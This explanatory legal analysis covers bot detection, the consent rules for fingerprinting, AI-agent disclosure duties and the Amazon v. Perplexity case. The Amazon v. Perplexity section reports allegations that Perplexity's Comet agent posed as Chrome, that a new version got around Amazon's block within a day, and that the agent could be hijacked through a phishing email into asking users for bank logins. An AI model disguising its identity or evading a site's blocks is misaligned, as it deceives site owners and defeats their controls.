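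Contracts could settle questions that a signature doesn't. A ticket seller might let an operator's agents buy tickets if the operator agreed to sign every request, limit each customer to four tickets and cover the cost of mistakes. The seller wouldn't need to know who the customers were until they paid. But 50 operators negotiating separately with each of 10,000 sites would need 500,000 agreements, so most sites would probably have to rely on standard terms from a company such as Cloudflare.

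Governments could also require operators to sign their agents' requests. Courts may push operators to do so too, since Amazon has sued Perplexity over a shopping agent that it says posed as an ordinary browser. Cloud agents could keep using shared keys if the law required them to name only the operator, but a requirement to name the user would end users' anonymity even when an agent is just reading a page. Either rule would be hard to enforce against someone who runs an open-source agent on their own laptop, because that person is both the operator and the user.

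## What do privacy, disclosure and computer-access laws allow?

In the EU, a website generally needs a visitor's consent to fingerprint their browser, even to detect bots, unless the check is strictly necessary for a service the visitor asked for. AI disclosure laws in the EU and several US states protect people who deal with an AI system, but they don't clearly require an agent to identify itself to a website. In August 2026, a US appeals court found that when a shopper sends a local agent to Amazon, the shopper, not the agent's developer, is accessing Amazon's computers, so the developer probably hasn't broken federal hacking law. Amazon can still try to keep agents out through its terms of service.

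### When fingerprinting needs consent

Two EU laws apply to bot detection. The ePrivacy Directive covers reading information from a visitor's device, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers what the site then does with any personal data.

Under Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, a site must explain its purpose and get the user's consent before it stores or accesses information on their device. The two exceptions are for transmitting a communication and for whatever is strictly necessary to provide an online service the user explicitly requested.

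The rule covers more than cookies. In October 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national privacy regulators, adopted final guidelines on the rule's scope, which EDPB (2024) describes as an expansion of a 2014 opinion on device fingerprinting. According to Hunton's *EDPB Publishes Guidelines to Clarify Scope of EU Cookie Notice and Consent* (2023), the consultation draft also covered some data that a device processes locally and then sends, and some tracking by IP address. A script that reports a visitor's fonts or the gaps between their keystrokes would therefore need consent or an exception. An IP address falls under the rule if it comes from the user's own equipment, such as a home router with a fixed address, but not usually if a mobile carrier shares it among subscribers.

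Mondaq's *EDPB reiterates its broad reading of the cookie rule* (2023) notes that the final version changed little and warns that this broad reading may have unintended consequences. One consequence may be that privacy-protecting tokens also need consent. Article 5(3) protects everything stored on a device, not just personal data, so a site needs an exception or the visitor's agreement even to request an anonymous token from a browser.

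The guidelines don't settle how broadly the exceptions apply. In a 2012 opinion, the EDPB's predecessor accepted cookies that count failed logins, because they protect a service the user requested, but not cookies that protect other services. This distinction suggests the following answers for bot detection, though regulators could disagree about the third row.

| What the site does | Does it need consent? |
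|---|---|
| Counts requests from a mobile carrier's shared address | Probably not |
| Uses a cookie to count failed logins | No |
| Reads browser attributes to protect a login, then deletes them | Arguably not |
| Sends those attributes to a supplier that also uses them for its own purposes | Yes |
| Records mouse movements to check that people see its advertisements | Yes |

Consent is an awkward basis for bot detection because bots can refuse it too. The GDPR requires consent to be freely given, and it isn't if the site blocks everyone who refuses. But if the site admits them without another check, bots will refuse so that they aren't detected.

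### The French reCAPTCHA cases

France's privacy regulator, CNIL, has applied the consent rule to Google's reCAPTCHA. In 2023, it fined the scooter rental company Cityscoot €125,000, mainly for tracking customers' locations too closely. CNIL's *Geolocation of rental scooters* also lists the company's failure to inform users and get their consent before reading information from their devices through reCAPTCHA.

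Cityscoot used reCAPTCHA when people created an account, logged in or recovered a password. According to Hunton's *CNIL Issues €125,000 Fine Against E-Scooter Rental Company*, the tool collected hardware and software details and sent them to Google for analysis. Using it to protect logins therefore did not by itself remove the need for consent.

That December, CNIL fined the payment company NS Cards France €105,000 in a case that also involved reCAPTCHA. CNIL's *Electronic payment* describes two separate fines, one for GDPR breaches and one over cookies and trackers. CNIL consulted 17 other European regulators about the GDPR breaches but could act alone on the cookies and trackers. A site with visitors across the EU may therefore face a different regulator in each country over the same fingerprinting script.

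Google decided in 2026 to let websites control how it uses reCAPTCHA data, so a site can now argue more easily that the data serves only the site's own security. But reCAPTCHA still reads information from the visitor's device, so the site would have to show that the check was strictly necessary.

### Fraud prevention and biometric data

The GDPR is more permissive about fraud prevention than the ePrivacy Directive. Recital 47 says that processing personal data counts as a legitimate interest when it is strictly necessary to prevent fraud, and Recital 49 says much the same about network security. To rely on this, a site must have a real interest, show that it needs the data, and check that visitors' rights don't outweigh its interest. But a legitimate interest under the GDPR doesn't replace consent under the ePrivacy Directive, so a bank with a legitimate interest in analysing a browser fingerprint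 could still break the law by collecting it without consent.

Stricter rules apply to biometric data. Article 4(14) of the GDPR counts data about behavioural characteristics as biometric if it allows or confirms the unique identification of a person, and Article 9 restricts using biometric data to uniquely identify someone. Suppose a ticket seller records Ana's typing for a minute, labels her "human" and deletes the recording. Article 9 probably doesn't apply, because the seller hasn't tried to identify her. If her bank compares the same recording with her typing from last month to confirm that it is her, Article 9 probably applies. The bank would then need her explicit consent or another exception, and a legitimate interest isn't one of the exceptions.

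The two examples can involve identical data. A seller that kept its recordings could later use them to recognise returning customers, so its promises about keeping and using them affect which rules it must follow.

### Exemptions for security

The European Commission proposed a clearer exemption in November 2025 in its Digital Omnibus package. A new Article 88a of the GDPR would let a site read personal data from a device without consent when necessary to maintain or restore the security of a service the user requested. This would help a bank detect stolen passwords. A shop that wanted to use the exemption to block price-comparison agents would have to explain why they threaten its security, since a threat to its profits would not be enough.

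The proposal has moved slowly, and by June 2026 sites still couldn't rely on its proposed exemption. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, said in *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) in March that the rules on access to devices remained unresolved in the Council, where member states negotiate. Another EDRi analysis (2026) argued that these rules should stay in the ePrivacy framework. Khoshbakht (2026) reported in mid-May that the European Parliament had not yet held a plenary vote on the file. The Council of the EU's revised compromise text, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), followed on 21 May. In June, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reported that the package's separate AI law had moved faster and reached a provisional agreement.

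The UK kept the EU's consent rule after Brexit, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lists some purposes that count as strictly necessary, including preventing or detecting fraud connected with a service the user requested. This covers detecting someone who pays with a stolen card more clearly than detecting someone who copies public prices.

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) has been much less tolerant of fingerprinting for advertising. In December 2024, Google announced that it would no longer prohibit companies using its advertising products from fingerprinting people. The ICO called the change "irresponsible", partly because people can't clear a fingerprint as they can a cookie. Its criticism doesn't rule out every security check, but a site that collected fingerprints to catch fraud couldn't simply pass them to its advertising team.

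### Must an agent say that it is an agent?

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires some AI systems to identify themselves, starting on 2 August 2026. Its first paragraph covers systems "intended to interact directly with natural persons". Their providers, usually the developers, must design them so that people learn they are dealing with AI no later than the first interaction, unless this is already obvious.

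"Natural persons" means human beings. When Ana's agent fills in a ticket seller's order form, it interacts with Ana and with a server. Ana already knows the agent is AI, and the server isn't a natural person. An employee might read the order later, but reading it is hardly a direct interaction. Article 50(1) therefore probably doesn't require the agent to tell the seller anything.

The rules are different if the agent opens a chat with the seller's staff, because it is then talking to a person. A developer that intended its agent to hold such conversations would have to make sure the employee knew they were talking to AI. It would not have to disclose anything else, so Ana could remain anonymous.

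The duty applies to the provider, so Ana doesn't break this paragraph of the Act by using an agent that fails to identify itself. Open-source agents aren't exempt, because the Act's general exception for open-source systems doesn't apply to those that Article 50 covers. The Commission's proposed changes to the Act would have given existing systems more time to mark AI-generated content, but not more time to tell people that they are dealing with AI.

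California's bot disclosure law, in force since 2019, prohibits using a bot to interact with another person online while intending to mislead them about its artificial identity. It applies only if the aim is also to deceive them about the content of the communication in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. "Person" includes companies, so an agent dealing with a shop's website could in principle be interacting with a person under this law.

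Most shopping agents still wouldn't break this law. An agent that posed as Chrome to place a genuine order might mislead the shop about its identity but not about the order. The law also defines a bot as an online account whose actions are all, or nearly all, automated, so Ana's shopping account wouldn't count if she often used it herself.

| What Ana's agent does | EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | California's bot law |
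|---|---|---|
| Fills in an order form truthfully | Probably no duty to disclose | Probably no duty to disclose |
| Chats with a human support worker | The developer must ensure disclosure if the agent is meant for this | A duty only if it deceives the worker to encourage a sale or influence a vote |
| Poses as a happy customer to sell her old laptop | The developer must ensure disclosure if the agent is meant to talk to buyers | Probably a violation if the agent has its own account |

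Newer state laws mostly protect consumers. A 2025 Maine law bars businesses from using chatbots that could mislead customers into thinking they are talking to a human. Utah requires businesses to disclose their use of generative AI in some consumer transactions if a customer clearly asks. A 2025 California law covers companion chatbots. These laws deal with bots that businesses use to talk to customers, rather than shopping agents that talk to businesses on a customer's behalf.

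Websites can try to fill this gap with contracts. Amazon's Conditions of Use require agents to identify themselves, and its dispute with Perplexity began over that requirement.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes the Comet browser, which includes an agent called the Assistant. *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a lawyer's letter, gives Amazon's account of its dispute with Perplexity. According to the letter, Perplexity was placing customers' orders in November 2024 through a few Amazon accounts that it managed itself, and it agreed to stop. In August 2025, Amazon found Comet's agent logging in to customers' own accounts. Amazon said that Comet presented itself as Google Chrome and that Perplexity refused to identify the agent. Amazon blocked the agent, but within 24 hours Perplexity released a new version that got around the block.

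Perplexity argued that an agent shouldn't have to identify itself. In a post reproduced in SNEOS's *Intelligent reply to Perplexity cofounder blog post* (2025), it said that a user's assistant "must be indistinguishable from you" and has the same permissions as the user. It also said that publishers and companies had no right to discriminate against people based on their choice of AI. Educated Guesswork makes a similar technical point: an agent sharing its user's cookies and passwords is "basically the user" from a site's perspective.

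Amazon objected that agents might miss the best price or delivery option and could expose customers' data. In its letter, Amazon cited reports that attackers could hijack Comet's agent to steal data, and that Comet would follow a phishing email to a malicious site and ask its user for bank login details. Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a rival product that undermined its advertising, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

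Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US hacking law, and its California equivalent. To succeed under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information and caused a loss of at least $5,000 within a year.

District Judge Maxine Chesney sided with Amazon in March 2026, relying on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, in which a company had kept accessing Facebook for its customers after Facebook told it to stop. She decided that Amazon's refusal mattered even if customers had authorised the agent, and ordered Perplexity to keep its agents off Amazon and destroy the data they had collected. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the order before it took effect (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for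 Now*, 2026).

On 4 August, the appeals court threw out the order. It was the first federal appeals court to consider how the CFAA applies to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). Its reasoning depended on how Comet works:

1. A user tells the Assistant to find a product on Amazon.
2. Comet requests the page from the user's computer, and the Assistant takes a screenshot.
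3. The user's computer sends the screenshot to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions.
4. Comet carries out the instructions on the user's computer, so Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly.

Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, writes that the clearest account of this process came from EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which supported Perplexity and was also signed by Mozilla. The court read "access" as entering a computer system, and the statute's word "whoever" as meaning a person. The Assistant was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", and Perplexity only received screenshots and sent instructions, so the user was the one who had accessed Amazon. In *Power Ventures*, by contrast, the company's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook without first passing through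 a user's machine.

According to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), the court also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary people criminally liable for using agents. The court found Amazon's evidence of harm weak and wrote that an order against Perplexity "would impair consumer choice".

### What the ruling leaves open

The ruling is about whether Amazon was likely to win, so the case isn't over. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that the result could differ for an agent with more autonomy, or one whose developer's servers communicate directly with the website. Cloud agents fit that description, so one that honestly signs its requests could be in a weaker position under hacking law than a local agent that passes for Chrome. If other courts follow the ruling,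 developers will have a legal reason to build the agents that are hardest for websites to recognise.

The court didn't decide whether an agent has to identify itself. It said Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service, and it didn't rule on claims based on contract or tort (civil wrongs such as trespass). Those claims could be brought against users as well as developers. In comments added to McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman warns that people could face serious legal risk if they had to check every site's terms before visiting. Goldman also accepts that sites need the power to keep out hostile traffic, but expects them to claim more power than they need.

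Amazon asked the court to reconsider, arguing that site owners were best placed to guard against "potentially destructive AI agents" (MLex, 2026). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On 21 September, Amazon filed a new version of its complaint that relied on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). The case was then back in the district court.

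That weekend, Amazon also began blocking Meta's agent, Muse, and showing its users a message saying that unauthorised agents violate the Conditions of Use. Amazon said that Muse didn't identify itself while browsing and appeared to store customers' login details. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent could use passwords without seeing them.

The ruling doesn't require Amazon to let agents in. Even if a developer avoids liability under hacking law, the site can still block its agent. But to enforce that block against an agent that doesn't identify itself, the site has to detect it, and in Europe the rules on fingerprinting may restrict how it does so.

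### What a detection system has to justify

The GDPR requires a site to collect no more personal data than it needs, tell people what the data is for, and delete it when it is no longer necessary. These principles matter for bot detection because less intrusive checks exist. Browser Polygraph needed only 28 values, most of which were the same for everyone using a given browser version. A site that collects hundreds of attributes should be able to explain why a check like that wouldn't work as well. It may be able to, since Browser Polygraph missed most account takeovers.

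The law sets no fixed retention period. A ticket seller could score Ana's mouse movements within a minute, delete the recording, and keep only the score and the reason for it in case she complained. But detecting updated agents also requires fresh recordings. Keeping every customer's movements indefinitely for this would be hard to justify, but a small group of paid volunteers could consent to provide recordings instead.

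Visitors can object when a site relies on its legitimate interests to process their data, and the site must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue, which may well include fraud prevention. Visitors can also ask for a copy of their data, but Article 11 of the GDPR doesn't require a site to collect extra information just to identify whose data it has. So someone who visits anonymously may have to identify themselves to find out why they were blocked.

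### Can people appeal?

The most relevant safeguard is Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts decisions that a computer makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Recital 71 gives the example of automatically refusing an online credit application. Where Article 22 allows such decisions because of a contract or the person's consent, the person can explain their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to review it.

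A CAPTCHA in front of a news article probably doesn't meet that standard, but a block that prevents someone from applying for a job or reaching their bank account might. For most people whom bot detectors inconvenience, the effect is probably too minor to qualify, even if using a privacy browser causes them the same trouble on every site they visit.

It may also be unclear who made the decision. Many sites buy a bot score from a supplier and block visitors who score above a certain number. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to a bot score that keeps someone out of their bank account, in which case both the supplier and the bank would have duties.

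The Commission's Digital Omnibus would have changed Article 22, but EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that the Council's first compromise appeared to drop those changes.

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users of online platforms another way to complain, but it mainly covers decisions about their posted content and accounts. A platform only has to send a statement of reasons if it knows how to contact the user. The law usually doesn't help someone who is blocked before logging in.

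A site could offer anonymous visitors an appeal before any law requires one. The block page could show a random reference number, which Ana could quote in a message without giving her name. The site would look up the reason for the block, and if it agreed that the detector had made a mistake, it could give her browser a temporary pass. It could delete the record after, say, 30 days.

Human review would be expensive. The detector in the earlier example wrongly flags 397 of every 100,000 human visits, and reviewing those cases at three minutes each would take about 20 hours. Bot operators could also use language models to write convincing appeals. A site might therefore let people try a different check first and save human review for banking, jobs, healthcare and public services.

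The law is even less clear when the blocked visitor is an agent. If a bank's detector correctly identifies Ana's agent and refuses to let it pay a bill, the refusal still affects Ana. If she can't use the website herself because of a disability, it may affect her as much as a block on her own browser. Article 22 protects her from certain automated decisions, but doesn't specify whether she has a right to be represented by software.
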